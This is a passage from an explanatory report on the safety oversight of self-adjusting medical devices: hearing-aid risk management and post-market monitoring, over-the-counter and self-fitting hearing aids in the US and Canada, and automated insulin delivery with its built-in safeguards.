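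- **A wearer who should not have the device.** The man's hearing in one ear got much worse last month. The aid makes up for some of the loss, and he puts off seeing a doctor.

The manufacturer can do more about noise reduction that removes speech than about audiogram errors or sudden hearing loss. It can run the noise reduction on thousands of recorded voices and measure how often it removes speech, though the recordings won't include every voice a wearer hears. Fitting software could flag an implausible audiogram, but one with the left and right ears swapped usually looks plausible. For sudden hearing loss, the manufacturer can only state who the aid is for and when to see a doctor. An audiologist can look in the wearer's ears, repeat the hearing test and ask when the trouble started.

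The audiologist knows much less about the device. In the invented example above, a misread scene causes pain for one wearer in a hundred each year. An audiologist with 200 such patients would see about two cases a year and have little reason to connect them. A manufacturer with 100,000 wearers would have about 1,000, enough to find the pattern if the wearers or their clinics reported them.

### What the instructions hand to the provider

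Van Vroonhoven divides the risk information in a manufacturer's instructions for use into two kinds. Information for safety consists of instructions, such as to test for discomfort before setting the limit. Disclosure of residual risk describes a danger that remains after all the controls are in place, so that the user can decide whether the device suits a particular patient. For example, a manufacturer might disclose that its noise reduction sometimes removes unfamiliar voices. An audiologist could then choose a milder setting, or another aid, for a patient who spends the day talking to strangers.

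A hearing aid's user guide can help an audiologist judge the automatic functions only if it covers them. *Review of Reported Adverse Events Associated With Prescription Hearing Aids* (Lu, Husein and Jeyakumar, 2025) summarizes the side effects listed in user guides from GN, WS Audiology and Sonova, which include dizziness, tinnitus, ear pain, skin reactions and a build-up of wax. A wearer needs to know about these, but they don't help an audiologist judge how an automatic program will behave in a noisy office.

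When providers don't follow an instruction, the risk is higher than the manufacturer's documents suggest. Suppose the default limit is too high for 1,000 wearers, and a discomfort test would catch 90% of these cases. If every provider does the test, 100 wearers keep the wrong limit. If only a quarter of providers do it, 775 do. A quarter is a plausible guess, since manufacturers' trainers estimated that about that share of providers did the probe-tube check.

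Those trainers worked for the manufacturers, so the companies had reason to know that clinics skip steps. Under ISO 14971 this makes the omission foreseeable, and a company can't treat the risk as controlled just because the manual tells audiologists to do the step. It could design the fitting software so that an audiologist can't finish without entering measured discomfort levels. That would be a protective measure rather than just an instruction, although a hurried audiologist could still enter a guess.

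### Drift and autonomy in machine learning devices

Manufacturers of hearing aids that use machine learning have had extra guidance since June 2026, when ISO published the technical specification ISO/TS 24971-2. It builds on AAMI TIR 34971, a 2023 report from a US standards body. The final draft, which ISO (2026) put to a vote in February, explains how to apply the existing steps of ISO 14971 to machine learning, and adds no new process or requirements to that standard.

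One concern is drift, a decline in performance as conditions move away from those in the training data. Drift can occur even if the network is locked, meaning that it no longer changes. For example, a company might train a scene classifier on one country's voices and then sell the hearing aid in another. Or users might start taking video calls, and the classifier might treat the caller's voice as background television because it comes from a loudspeaker.

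Manufacturers are now expected to plan how often they will check for drift, what will trigger retraining and when they will return to an earlier version, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a testing and certification organization. But NSF notes that the specification does not develop thresholds for detecting drift, so a hearing-aid company has to set its own limit on how many extra scenes the device can misread.

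NSF also finds that the specification assumes people can mark a model's answers right or wrong. They can do this for a classifier that detects speech, but not for software that infers which person the wearer wants to hear, because no recording contains the answer.

The specification also has a six-level scale of autonomy, from manual support at Level 0 to full autonomy with continuous learning at Level 5. A hearing aid with a locked classifier chooses and applies settings without anyone's approval, but it would fall below Level 5 because it does not learn. ISO's draft describes human oversight as "critical" for devices that act with little or no direct involvement by the user, and European law also treats oversight as a way to control risk. For a hearing aid, oversight can only mean setting limits beforehand, letting the wearer override the aid, and reviewing the results later.

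Continuous learning makes testing harder. When a manufacturer retrains a model, it can test the new version once before sending it to everyone, and in the United States it can get some planned changes approved in advance. If each aid learns from its own wearer, there may soon be thousands of versions that the manufacturer has never tested individually. A fixed output limit is then even more useful because it applies to every version.

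The specification excludes large language models and generative AI, so it would not cover a generative assistant like TeleHear AI. The general process in ISO 14971 would still apply to any such assistant that counts as part of a medical device.

### How well monitoring after sale finds problems

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to actively collect information about a device after it goes on sale, not just wait for complaints. They must check whether new hazards have appeared, whether known risks have grown, and whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. If they find a problem, they must reopen the risk file and may have to correct devices already in use.

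A manufacturer that recalls a device may correct it instead of taking it away. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to FDA recall records. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these events. About 43% of the events came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route, 510(k). That route does not require prospective testing in people. Devices without reported clinical validation had higher odds of recall (odds ratio 2.8). The study left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so it would miss faults fixed that way.

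*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 5.8% of AI-enabled devices had been recalled by July 2023, a lower share than for other 510(k) devices. Many AI-enabled devices are fairly new, though, and have had less time to fail.

A low recall rate is reassuring only if the warning systems work. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 903 devices against two sources: MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse-event reports, and safety notices from 18 European countries. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices, after a median of 458 days. For 22 of those 43, neither source contained any sign of a problem. Of the devices that did appear in at least one source, 27% were recalled, compared with 2.7% of the rest. Part of that link is circular, because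 a European notice often announces the same sort of correction as a recall.

Problems with how people used a device were associated with about three times the risk of recall, but the estimate was very uncertain (hazard ratio 3.33, with a 95% range from 0.97 to 10.71). Devices that combined software with hardware, as hearing aids do, had a recall rate of 12%, compared with 2% for software alone. These findings provide little direct evidence about hearing aids, because radiology accounted for 692 of the 903 devices, and ear, nose and throat devices were in a group of 74 that also covered ten other specialties.

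The adverse-event reports also have gaps. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers 943 reports on AI-enabled devices from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the events, possibly because their manufacturers were more diligent about reporting. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether a health professional had made the report, compared with 43% for medical devices in general.

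Babic and colleagues also argue that the reporting system cannot register some failures. Suppose software gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. The software is badly wrong, but no single result is a malfunction that someone could report. A scene classifier has the same problem. It is normal for one to misclassify a restaurant once, and only a count over many wearers would show that it makes such errors too often.

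The reports on prescription hearing aids are mostly about physical faults. Lu, Husein and Jeyakumar found 504 usable reports in MAUDE from January 2014 to September 2024, or about 1.14 for every 100,000 aids sold. These described 829 events, including:

- 180 chargers that overheated, melted or caught fire;
- 137 aids that broke or fell apart, 96 of which left a piece in someone's ear;
- 13 software or programming problems;
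- 11 aids that gave no hearing benefit;
- 2 cases of excess sound output.

Two cases of excess output among an estimated 44 million aids could mean that output limits work very well, or that people don't report loud aids to the FDA. The manufacturer GN accounted for 383 of the 504 reports and Oticon for four, but the database can't show how much of this difference comes from the products and how much from reporting habits. People for whom an aid is unsuitable are also hard to find in the database. An earlier paper, *A Retrospective Study of the Adverse Events Associated With Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* (Lu and Jeyakumar, 2024), found a report of a patient with hearing loss in one ear who had bought an aid not meant for that condition, but excluded it from its count of adverse events.

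A wearer whose hearing aids are poorly adjusted misses a little more of each conversation, gets tired and eventually stops wearing them. Sudden injury is rare. In *Investigating the prevalence and impact of device-related problems*, Bennett, Kosovich and colleagues (2020) surveyed 413 hearing-aid users at seven Australian clinics, and 98% had at least one current problem. For 44%, the aids made some sounds too loud. Among those who answered a follow-up question about this, 37% had not asked their clinic for help, and 63% had asked but still had the problem. Overall, users had told their clinics about fewer than half of their problems. Fewer than a third of the people invited took part, and the survey did not ask how bad each problem was, so 44% is not a rate of harm, though it is far more than two reports in a decade would suggest.

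Most of these problems would go unreported even if every manufacturer followed the US rules, so under-reporting, the usual explanation, can't fully account for their absence. A manufacturer has to report a malfunction only if a recurrence could cause death or serious injury, and a hearing aid that makes cutlery sound harsh doesn't meet that threshold.

Manufacturers' duties under ISO 14971 extend beyond preventing injuries. Van Vroonhoven lists a smaller benefit in practice than expected as one reason for a new review. On this reading, a company should investigate if many wearers give up on an automatic program, even if nobody is injured. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI, quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, also states that manufacturers should have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. Babic and colleagues would go further and have manufacturers send the FDA performance updates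 every three months.

Hearing-aid companies have some of the means to detect problems with automatic adjustments. If the aids' logs showed many more wearers turning the volume down after an update, for example, that would be worth investigating. Wearers can also describe a problem as it happens, through a phone app like the one in *Real-life and real-time hearing aid experiences*. In that study, however, only people whose clinician had switched the feature on in the fitting software could use it.

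## Over-the-counter hearing aids: fitting and adjustment with no clinician

The woman with the 44 dB loss could also buy a hearing aid without going to a clinic. Since October 17, 2022, American shops and websites have been able to sell hearing aids over the counter to adults who believe they have mild to moderate hearing loss. No professional has to test her hearing first, set a maximum output for her or measure the sound in her ear canal. Her aid can still adjust itself all day, and only she and the manufacturer can notice if it adjusts badly.

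Congress ordered the new category in 2017, and FDA's *Medical Devices; Ear, Nose, and Throat Devices; Establishing Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* (2022) explains the reasons for its specific requirements. About 30 million Americans have hearing loss, but only about a fifth of those who could benefit from a hearing aid seek help. The agency blamed cost, stigma and doubts about whether aids are worth the price. It expected the rule to save buyers about $63 million a year and to cost manufacturers about $1 million.

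### What the rule puts in the clinician's place

The rule, printed in eCFR's *Over-the-counter hearing aid controls*, turns some of the audiologist's decisions into fixed requirements for the device and leaves the rest to the buyer:

| Task of the audiology provider | Over the counter |
|---|---|
| Test hearing | The buyer's own impression, sometimes with a test built into the product |
| Look for ear disease | A list of warning signs on the package and in the instructions |
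| Set a maximum output for this patient | One ceiling for everyone |
| Choose the gain | The buyer picks a preset or fits the aid with software |
| Check the fit in the ear | A design that keeps every part at least 10 mm from the eardrum |
| Follow up | A volume control, the manufacturer's contact details and a notice of its return policy |

Sellers may not supply anyone under 18, though they do not have to check a buyer's age. The hearing loss only has to be "perceived", so the buyer needs no measurement. Some commenters on the draft wanted the FDA to require an audiogram or an examination first, and others wanted to limit the category to mild loss. The FDA refused, partly because Congress had written "perceived" into the law. It also argued that an audiogram is a poor guide to who will benefit, since even an audiologist has to ask the patient how the aid sounds.

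The ceiling on output is 111 dB, or 117 dB while the aid is using compression that responds to the incoming sound. Testers measure it with a 90 dB tone and the volume turned all the way up. To choose these figures, the FDA drew on a workplace guideline that allows eight hours a day at 85 dBA, a scale adjusted for the ear's sensitivity, and halves the time for every 3 dB above that. The agency treats a level in dBA as roughly 5 dB lower than the same sound in the units of the rule. For an output of L dB, the daily allowance is therefore:

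480 minutes ÷ 2^((L − 5 − 85) / 3)

This gives 28 seconds at 120 dB, the higher of the two limits the FDA first proposed. It gives 56 seconds at 117 dB and 3 minutes 45 seconds at 111 dB. These times assume that the aid runs at its maximum without a break, which the FDA considers unlikely.

A group of hearing-care associations wanted an output limit of 110 dB and a 25 dB cap on gain, according to ASHA's *otc proposed regs and consensus comparison chart*. The FDA saw no meaningful difference in safety between 110 and 111 dB. It argued against much lower limits because an aid with too little headroom has to compress loud sounds more often, so people with moderate hearing loss would hear worse and might stop using it. The FDA also rejected the gain cap. The hearing-aid software that Apple and Samsung later brought to the agency can deliver 31.5 dB of gain, more than the cap would have allowed.

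A single output limit for all over-the-counter hearing aids protects users' hearing better than their comfort. Suppose an audiologist would have set a woman's maximum at 95 dB. An over-the-counter aid may legally reach 117 dB, so she has to turn the volume down herself in a noisy kitchen. The rule requires every over-the-counter aid to let users do this.

The FDA also distinguishes preset aids from self-fitting aids. A preset aid offers a few standard patterns of amplification, and the buyer picks the one that sounds best. A self-fitting aid derives settings for the individual wearer, either from a hearing test or from controls the wearer adjusts until speech sounds right. Manufacturers can usually sell preset aids without submitting them to the FDA first. Self-fitting aids need premarket review, for which the manufacturer must supply clinical data on the fitting method, tests of the sound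 output, an analysis of software hazards, and evidence that ordinary people can use the product correctly.

Both kinds of aid can have automatic functions. The FDA accepts software that selects the best sound profile from moment to moment, provided that it works from preferences the user has given it. Some products closely resemble prescription aids. The Vibe SF, for example, is based on Signia's Silk 1X and is sold directly to the wearer. Innolitics, a website that republishes FDA device summaries, describes it as self-fitting.

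### Bose: two wheels and no hearing test

The FDA authorized the first self-fitting hearing aid, a pair of Bose earbuds on a neckband, in October 2018, four years before the rule. Buyers took no hearing test and adjusted the sound with two wheels in a phone app. One wheel raised the gain and changed the compression in 12 frequency bands at once, following the settings that a prescription would give for increasing hearing loss. The other shifted the balance between bass and treble. The FDA's description, republished in Innolitics' *Bose Hearing Aid* (2018), includes feedback cancellation and steady-noise reduction, but no machine learning.

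Bose first had 50 adults turn the wheels in a laboratory while they listened to recordings. When the same person repeated the task, the settings differed by 3.9 dB on average, about as much as repeated probe-tube measurements differ. The settings also differed from the NAL-NL2 prescription by about 5 dB.

In the main trial, audiologists fitted 75 adults with a prototype and fine-tuned it a few days later. For the next month, 37 of them kept the audiologist's settings, while the other 38 lost access to those settings and adjusted the device themselves with the wheels. The self-fitters chose on average 1.9 dB less gain than the professionals had. Their choices correlated with their hearing loss almost as strongly as the professionals' did (0.65 versus 0.70). Speech understanding in noise and two questionnaires on everyday hearing showed no disadvantage for self-fitting, although the questionnaire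 results include only 30 and 28 of the 38 self-fitters.

The primary outcome was which settings participants preferred when they compared their own with the professional's in daily life, without knowing which was which. The self-fitters strongly preferred their own. But blinding does not remove the effect of habit, because the self-fitters had listened to their own settings for weeks, while the other group had grown used to the audiologist's.

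The Bose trial is good evidence that people can find reasonable settings by ear, but it did not test everything a buyer has to do. Audiologists chose the ear tips, so Bose tested that step separately with 20 people. Bose also excluded anyone with normal hearing or severe hearing loss, and the FDA acknowledged that the trial did not directly evaluate whether people can tell if the device is right for them.

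### Apple and Samsung: adding a hearing test

Apple's Hearing Aid Feature, which the FDA authorized in September 2024, is software for AirPods Pro 2 earbuds. It needs an audiogram, either from a professional or from a test on the user's phone. A formula that Apple has not published turns the audiogram into settings, which the user adjusts with three sliders for amplification, tone and left-right balance. The FDA also approved a plan for later changes to the gain. The FDA's summary, available as Innolitics' *Hearing Aid Feature (HAF)* (2024), does not describe the software learning from the wearer.

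Apple's trial enrolled 118 people at three American sites. Their hearing ranged from near normal, with some perceived difficulty, to moderate loss, and none regularly used hearing aids. All wore AirPods for about a month. An audiologist set the earbuds for half of the participants using the NAL-NL2 formula and could fine-tune the settings at a second visit. The other half used Apple's formula and the sliders.

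On a seven-question survey of use, benefit and satisfaction, the audiologists' group averaged 26.6 points and the self-fitters 25.5. Apple had decided in advance that self-fitting would pass if it was no more than 3 points worse. The difference was 1.17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 in favor of self-fitting to 2.39 against it, so it passed. The FDA's conclusion that both groups had the same perceived benefit slightly overstates how well self-fitting did. When the analysts removed one person who should not have been enrolled, the interval ran from 0.01 to 2.46, entirely in favor of the audiologists' group. Professional fitting probably did slightly better, but by less than the amount Apple had defined as important.

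The results also varied between sites, and nobody could explain why. Self-fitters scored about 1.5 points higher than the audiologists' group at the largest site, but about 3 points lower at the other two, which is the whole margin. The FDA did not consider this variation clinically significant, but it makes the average less reassuring for any one buyer.

Both groups' settings came from hearing tests done by professionals, so the trial could not show what happens when someone takes the test alone. In a separate study of 202 people, Apple compared professional audiograms with those from its own test. For the 173 people with mild to moderate loss, it calculated the gain the feature would give from each of the two audiograms. Across the test frequencies, more than 98% of the differences in gain were within 5 dB, above the 90% Apple needed. The few larger differences could still be concentrated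 in a handful of people, and nobody in this comparison used the resulting settings in daily life.

A further study of the AirPods hearing test, published in *Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery* in 2026, found the test's accuracy clinically acceptable, according to Engadget's *Your Apple AirPods Pro can test your hearing in five minutes*. Engadget adds that the studies so far have been small and that the test needs a quiet room and a complete seal in the ear.

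The FDA cleared Samsung's Hearing Aid Feature for Galaxy earbuds on July 31, 2026, after a month-long study of 103 participants that evaluated Samsung's hearing test and self-fitting together. The self-fitting group used audiograms from Samsung's test, while audiologists fitted the other group with NAL-NL2, which Samsung's software also uses (FDA, 2026). Average benefit on a questionnaire about everyday listening was 16.6 points for the self-fitting group and 15.6 for the audiologist-fitted group. In a separate study of 367 people, results from Samsung's test typically differed from a clinic's by 3.75 dB.

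Scores varied more among the self-fitters (standard deviation 21.9 points) than among the audiologists' patients (16.5 points). If the scores followed a bell curve, about 22% of the self-fitters and 17% of the audiologists' patients would have had no benefit or been worse off. The difference in spread may be due to chance in a study this small, but it is what one would expect if most people fit themselves well and a few fit themselves very badly.

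Samsung's approved plan for updates does not allow algorithms to learn in the field, so the earbuds don't learn what their wearer likes. The company must also lock each new version before release. However, the feedback canceller contains an adaptive filter, which keeps retuning itself during use as sound leaks from the earbud back to the microphone.

These trials are too small to rule out uncommon harm. None of the 97 people who fitted their own hearing aids in the Bose and Apple studies had a device-related injury. By a common rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of people, the true injury rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ 97, or about 3%.

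### Trials outside the approval process

The manufacturers' trials also lacked a placebo group, which matters when the main outcome is how people rate their own hearing. Humes and colleagues (2017) included one when they randomized 154 adults aged 55 to 79 with mild to moderate hearing loss to three groups. The first group had full care from an audiologist. The second chose their own aids from a set that the researchers had programmed for common patterns of hearing loss. The third, the placebo group, received aids set to give no useful amplification.

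After six weeks, both groups with working aids had benefited, and those who chose their own aids had benefited only slightly less than the audiologists' patients. They were less satisfied, though, and 55% said they were likely to buy the aids, compared with 81% of the audiologists' patients. In the placebo group, whose aids did almost nothing, 36% also said they were likely to buy them, so a satisfied buyer is weak evidence of a good fitting. The aids that people chose for themselves resembled today's preset devices, so the results apply more to those devices than to self-fitting software.

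De Sousa and colleagues (2023) tested a self-fitting aid, the Lexie Lumen, in a randomized trial with 64 participants. Everyone had the same model, and either an audiologist or the wearer set it up. The self-fitters rated their hearing higher after two weeks, but by six weeks there was no meaningful difference. A follow-up at about eight months also found none, but it reached only 44 of the 64, and people who had stopped using their aids may have been less inclined to respond. Some of the researchers had financial ties to the company behind the Lexie.

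The trials suggest that adults with mild to moderate hearing loss don't always need a professional to set the gain. How well self-fitting compares with professional fitting also depends on what the professional does. In Amlani's chart review, self-fitters did better than patients left with the manufacturer's first fit. But every participant in the Bose, Apple, Samsung and Humes trials had met the researchers' criteria for hearing loss before getting a device, and people who buy one in a shop don't have to.

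### Choosing oneself as a patient

A buyer with normal hearing may waste money on an aid. A buyer with severe loss may find it too weak and conclude that hearing aids don't work. The most serious error is mistaking a symptom of disease for ordinary aging.

The approval studies can't be used to estimate how often buyers make these mistakes, because researchers screened the participants. They do show that careful people can make them too. Among Bose's 75 volunteers, three had a conductive component to their hearing loss, meaning that something was obstructing sound before it reached the inner ear, and two had a marked difference between their ears. Under Bose's own instructions, people with a noticeable difference should see a professional. Conductive loss shows up as an air-bone gap, which is on the warning list for prescription aids but not on the list in Apple's instructions, presumably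 because buyers can't measure it.

A built-in hearing test helps with only some mistakes. Samsung (2026) describes a five-minute test that sorts each ear into normal hearing or mild, moderate, severe or profound loss. A buyer who has badly misjudged their degree of loss will probably find out from the result. Because the test measures each ear separately, software could also point out a large difference between them instead of relying on the user to notice it.

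The hearing test cannot identify the cause of a loss. Suppose a man's ear canal is blocked with wax and he hears 30 dB worse on that side. The earbuds measure the loss accurately, the formula gives the right gain for it, and he hears better, but he needed someone to look in his ear. A more accurate test would not have helped him, because the tones measure only how much he hears.

The label is therefore the main safeguard against missing hidden ear disease. When the FDA authorized the Bose aid, labelling was the only measure it listed against a missed or delayed diagnosis. Its order for Apple's feature (FDA, 2024) adds clinical data, usability tests and software checks. However, Apple's main clinical study compared settings and did not measure whether users with ear disease recognized that they had it. The label works only if someone reads it and applies it honestly.

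A questionnaire could make buyers go through the signs one at a time. Researchers at Northwestern University and the Mayo Clinic developed one, the Consumer Ear Disease Risk Assessment, for people considering a hearing aid without seeing a doctor. The US rule doesn't require anything like it. Whether such a tool helps depends on how common disease is among buyers, as some invented figures show. Suppose 200 of 10,000 buyers have a condition that needs treatment, and the questionnaire catches 90% of them but also flags 25% of everyone else:

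- 180 people with a condition get the advice they need, and 20 do not.
- 2,450 people without one also get told to see a doctor.

Only about one in fifteen of those flagged would have anything to treat. If the advice is optional, that many false alarms may be acceptable in order to find 180 cases. If the seller had to refuse everyone flagged, a quarter of buyers would be back in the queue to see a clinician, which over-the-counter sales were meant to shorten. Questionnaires can also look better when tested on clinic patients than they would in a shop, because disease is more common among people who have already gone to a clinic.

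### Canada opens the market

In the United States, the federal rule on over-the-counter hearing aids overrides state law, so states cannot require a professional's involvement. In Canada, the national regulator licenses the devices, but provincial law can still block their sale. Canadian provinces have therefore been debating again whether people should be able to choose hearing aids without a professional, with the American products already on the market.

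British Columbia was the first province to allow over-the-counter sales, in June 2026, and it argued for them mostly on grounds of cost. Fraser Valley News Network's *Province Approving Access to Over-the-counter Hearing Aids* (2026) quotes the province's seniors advocate, Dan Levitt, who put the cost of hearing aids at up to $11,000. The province expects cheaper devices to help people without extended health coverage and to get others to act on their hearing earlier. CHCPBC's *Expanded access to over-the-counter hearing aids* (2026), a notice from the professional regulator, lists follow-up, device support and a move to prescription aids among the services audiologists can offer to people who chose an over-the-counter device, but the buyer has to ask for them.

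Ng (2026) reported in *AirPods Pro Hearing Aid Finally Arrives in Canada, But Not Everywhere* that Apple had turned on its hearing-aid feature in five provinces by late October. Ontario law bans the sale of a hearing aid without a prescription, so manufacturers have to keep the function switched off in earbuds sold there.

A task force of Ontario's College of Audiologists and Speech-Language Pathologists studied over-the-counter hearing aid sales from May 2025 to February 2026 and largely supported them, with conditions. CityNews' *Ontario could soon allow the sale of over-the-counter hearing aids* (2026) reports that the task force wanted to keep the prescription system and limit over-the-counter sales to adults with perceived mild to moderate hearing loss and no serious medical symptoms, who can handle the technology and seek help when they need it.

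The last condition is hard to meet. Even the clinic patients in Bennett's survey did not report most of their problems, and getting help is harder for a buyer with no clinic. However, the task force argued that easier access would bring more people into hearing care, and for someone who would otherwise do nothing, the alternative to an imperfect aid is no aid.

Cost makes that situation common. Ontario pays up to 75% of the price of a prescribed aid, to a maximum of $500 per aid. If Levitt's $11,000 is the price of a pair, the subsidy would leave $10,000 to pay. Over-the-counter devices will get no subsidy, so they will most help people who can afford earbuds but not a prescription fitting. Anyone who already owns a compatible pair would pay even less.

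Not all professionals want to keep the market closed. Quebec law reserves sales for hearing-aid dispensers, but Paul-André Gallant, the head of the order that represents audiologists, has called for a quick change, according to 98.5 FM's *AirPods Pro en appareils auditifs*. His members have less to lose from a change than the dispensers do.

Ontario announced on October 20, 2026 that it would go ahead with over-the-counter sales of hearing aids. The government planned to include the legal change in its fall economic update, according to CityNews' *Ontario to allow over-the-counter hearing aids for sale in the province* (2026). In early November, the changes were not yet in force and the province had not published detailed requirements, according to Legal 500's *Ontario Opens The Door To Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* (2026). The province had therefore not settled whether the seller or the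 software must check that a buyer belongs to the group the task force described. Samsung planned to release its feature in the United States and selected other markets before the end of 2026.

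## Automated insulin delivery: a dose every few minutes, reviewed at intervals

Automated insulin pumps make hundreds of dosing decisions a day with no clinician watching, even though if any device needed a clinician to approve every automatic adjustment, it would be this one. A badly adjusted hearing aid rarely injures anyone, and the wearer can take it out, but insulin leaves much less room for error. People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin and die without it. Too much can lower their blood glucose far enough to cause seizures, coma or death within hours, and too little for several hours can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

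### One dose, step by step

A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes and sends the reading to a control algorithm, which in the Omnipod 5 runs on the Pod. The algorithm predicts glucose levels and calculates a dose, and the pump delivers it through a thin tube under the skin. The next readings reflect that dose, which makes the system a closed loop.

Suppose a man's glucose is rising. The algorithm forecasts that it would reach 200 mg/dL if no insulin were at work in his body. His target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers his glucose by about 45. (These figures are invented, and commercial algorithms are more complicated.)

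- He needs (200 − 110) ÷ 45 = 2.0 units in total.
- Earlier doses have left 0.8 units still active, so he is 1.2 units short.
- The algorithm spreads this correction over 30 minutes, or six steps: 1.2 ÷ 6 = 0.20 units now.
- His base rate of 0.6 units an hour adds 0.05, for a calculated dose of 0.25 units.
- The cap on any single step is four times the base dose, or 0.20 units, so the pump delivers 0.20.

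Five minutes later the algorithm repeats the calculation with a new reading and slightly more active insulin to subtract.

Now suppose the sensor reads 90 mg/dL too high. The man's glucose was really heading for 110 mg/dL, so he needed no correction. The algorithm gives him one anyway, with about a unit of insulin in the first hour. Together with the 0.8 units already active, that is enough to take his glucose below 30 mg/dL over the next few hours, a level that can kill. The sensor would meanwhile show about 117 mg/dL, which looks healthy, so his symptoms might be the only warning.

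The cap on each dose slows this down but does not prevent it. Insulin stays in the body for hours, so a series of small doses, each within the cap, can add up to a large one. A hearing aid's output limit does not have this problem, because sound stops when the aid goes quiet. The algorithm limits the total by subtracting active insulin from its forecast, but here the forecast is already wrong.

### Safeguards that act without a clinician

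A pump can't take insulin back, so the main automatic defense against low glucose is to stop delivery early. The simplest controllers in FDA's *Product Classification* only suspend and resume insulin according to set glucose thresholds. Medtronic's version suspends insulin when it predicts low glucose. FDA cleared it as separate software in February 2026, according to the agency's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026).

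The algorithm cannot make a forecast without sensor data. After 20 minutes without readings, the Omnipod 5 delivers no more than its programmed base rate, according to the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics. In automatic mode, the pump otherwise does not use that rate after the first Pod, so an outdated setting can take effect again when a sensor fails. This is a reason to check the rate during periodic review.

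When glucose doesn't respond to insulin as expected, the Omnipod 5 may issue an "Automated Delivery Restriction" alert, which prompts the user to find out why. Such alarms are a form of review by exception, but the reviewer is a patient or parent, who may have to respond in the middle of the night.

US regulation makes several of these safeguards compulsory for one type of product. An interoperable automated glycemic controller is dosing software that can work with sensors and pumps from other companies. The first was Control-IQ, from the US company Tandem, which the FDA authorized in December 2019. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the "special controls" that every such product must meet. The manufacturer has to:

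- supply clinical data representative of the people who will use the controller, and a study showing that they can use it safely;
- show that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump;
- accept glucose readings only from sensors, and command only pumps, that meet the FDA's own standards for connected devices, unless the agency agrees to an alternative;
- store a record of every command, malfunction, alarm and lost connection;
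- agree with the makers of the connected devices on who handles complaints and injury reports.

The order also lists measures against each risk. Those against harm from a wrong dose are clinical data, software testing, user training and labelling about which insulins are compatible. The order doesn't require a clinician to check doses. It involves clinicians through a training plan, which may include information to help prescribers choose suitable patients. The FDA thus relies on testing before sale, a judgement of the patient's suitability before use, and a log for working out what went wrong.

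When the agency authorized Control-IQ, it warned that wrong calculations and delayed insulin could still occur despite the testing, MobiHealthNews reported. The requirement for an approved sensor is particularly important because the dose calculation and the low-glucose suspension usually depend on the same readings, so one bad sensor can make both fail, as in the example above.

### The iLet: body weight and little else

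Most automated pumps need a clinician to enter some combination of base rates, sensitivity factors and mealtime ratios. The iLet "bionic pancreas", from the US company Beta Bionics, needs only the person's weight. Its algorithm starts dosing at once and keeps adapting to the wearer's needs, although its developers don't describe it as machine learning. At meals, the user enters only whether the amount of carbohydrate is usual, more than usual or less than usual. The pump then immediately gives about 75% of the insulin it estimates the meal requires, and the user can't change the dose. A clinician can change little except the glucose target of 120 mg/dL, which can be moved up or down by 10.

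*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) compared the iLet with usual care in 326 people aged 6 to 79. Everyone had a glucose sensor, and 30% of the usual-care group already used another automated pump. After 13 weeks, HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over roughly three months, had fallen from 7.9% to 7.3% in the iLet group and stayed at 7.7% in the usual-care group. The iLet users also spent 2.6 more hours a day in the range from 70 to 180 mg/dL, with no increase in the time their sensors showed low glucose.

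Severe lows, in which a person needs someone else's help, were too rare to compare well. Ten of the 219 iLet users had one, and the 107 people in usual care had three between them. The rates were 17.7 and 10.8 events per 100 people per year. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the trial can't rule out a real increase. Two of the researchers were employees and shareholders of Beta Bionics.

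The result is strong evidence that clinicians don't have to set insulin doses by hand for most patients. It is weaker evidence that patients can do without clinicians. Trial staff contacted everyone in the first two days and saw them four more times, in person or by video. The iLet users also had 64 unscheduled visits, compared with 12 in usual care, partly because people in usual care took their questions to their own doctors. Staff recorded 214 episodes of high glucose on the iLet, nearly all from a failure of the infusion set, the tube and needle site that carry the insulin. (They did not count such failures in the other group, so the two totals aren't comparable.)

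Two children using the iLet had high glucose for long periods while the pump was already giving the maximum insulin its algorithm allowed, and both were prescribed a separate long-acting insulin. The safety limit that protects most users from an overdose was too low for them, and the algorithm could not raise it. A clinician looking at two weeks of data could quickly see the problem without judging any individual dose.

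Other automated systems have shown a benefit too. An August 2026 review of randomized trials in children, *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, found that automated systems raised time in range by about 9 to 12 percentage points without increasing low glucose. The youngest children gained most. Across the trials, sustained use of the device was the factor most consistently linked to a larger benefit, so the review treats reliable hardware and proper training as clinical matters.

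### Type 2 diabetes and meals nobody announces

People with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin, but many eventually need more. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025) compared Tandem's newer Control-IQ+ with people's usual way of taking insulin. Tandem ran the 13-week trial, which had 319 participants at 21 centers, and both groups wore glucose sensors. HbA1c fell by 0.9 percentage points with automation and 0.3 without, and time in range was 64% with automation and 52% without. One person in the automated group had a severe low, which resolved after they ate carbohydrate, according to HCPLive (2025). A commentary quoted in the American College of Physicians' *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025) added that users will need to be attentive and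 able to troubleshoot, so the suitability judgement still matters.

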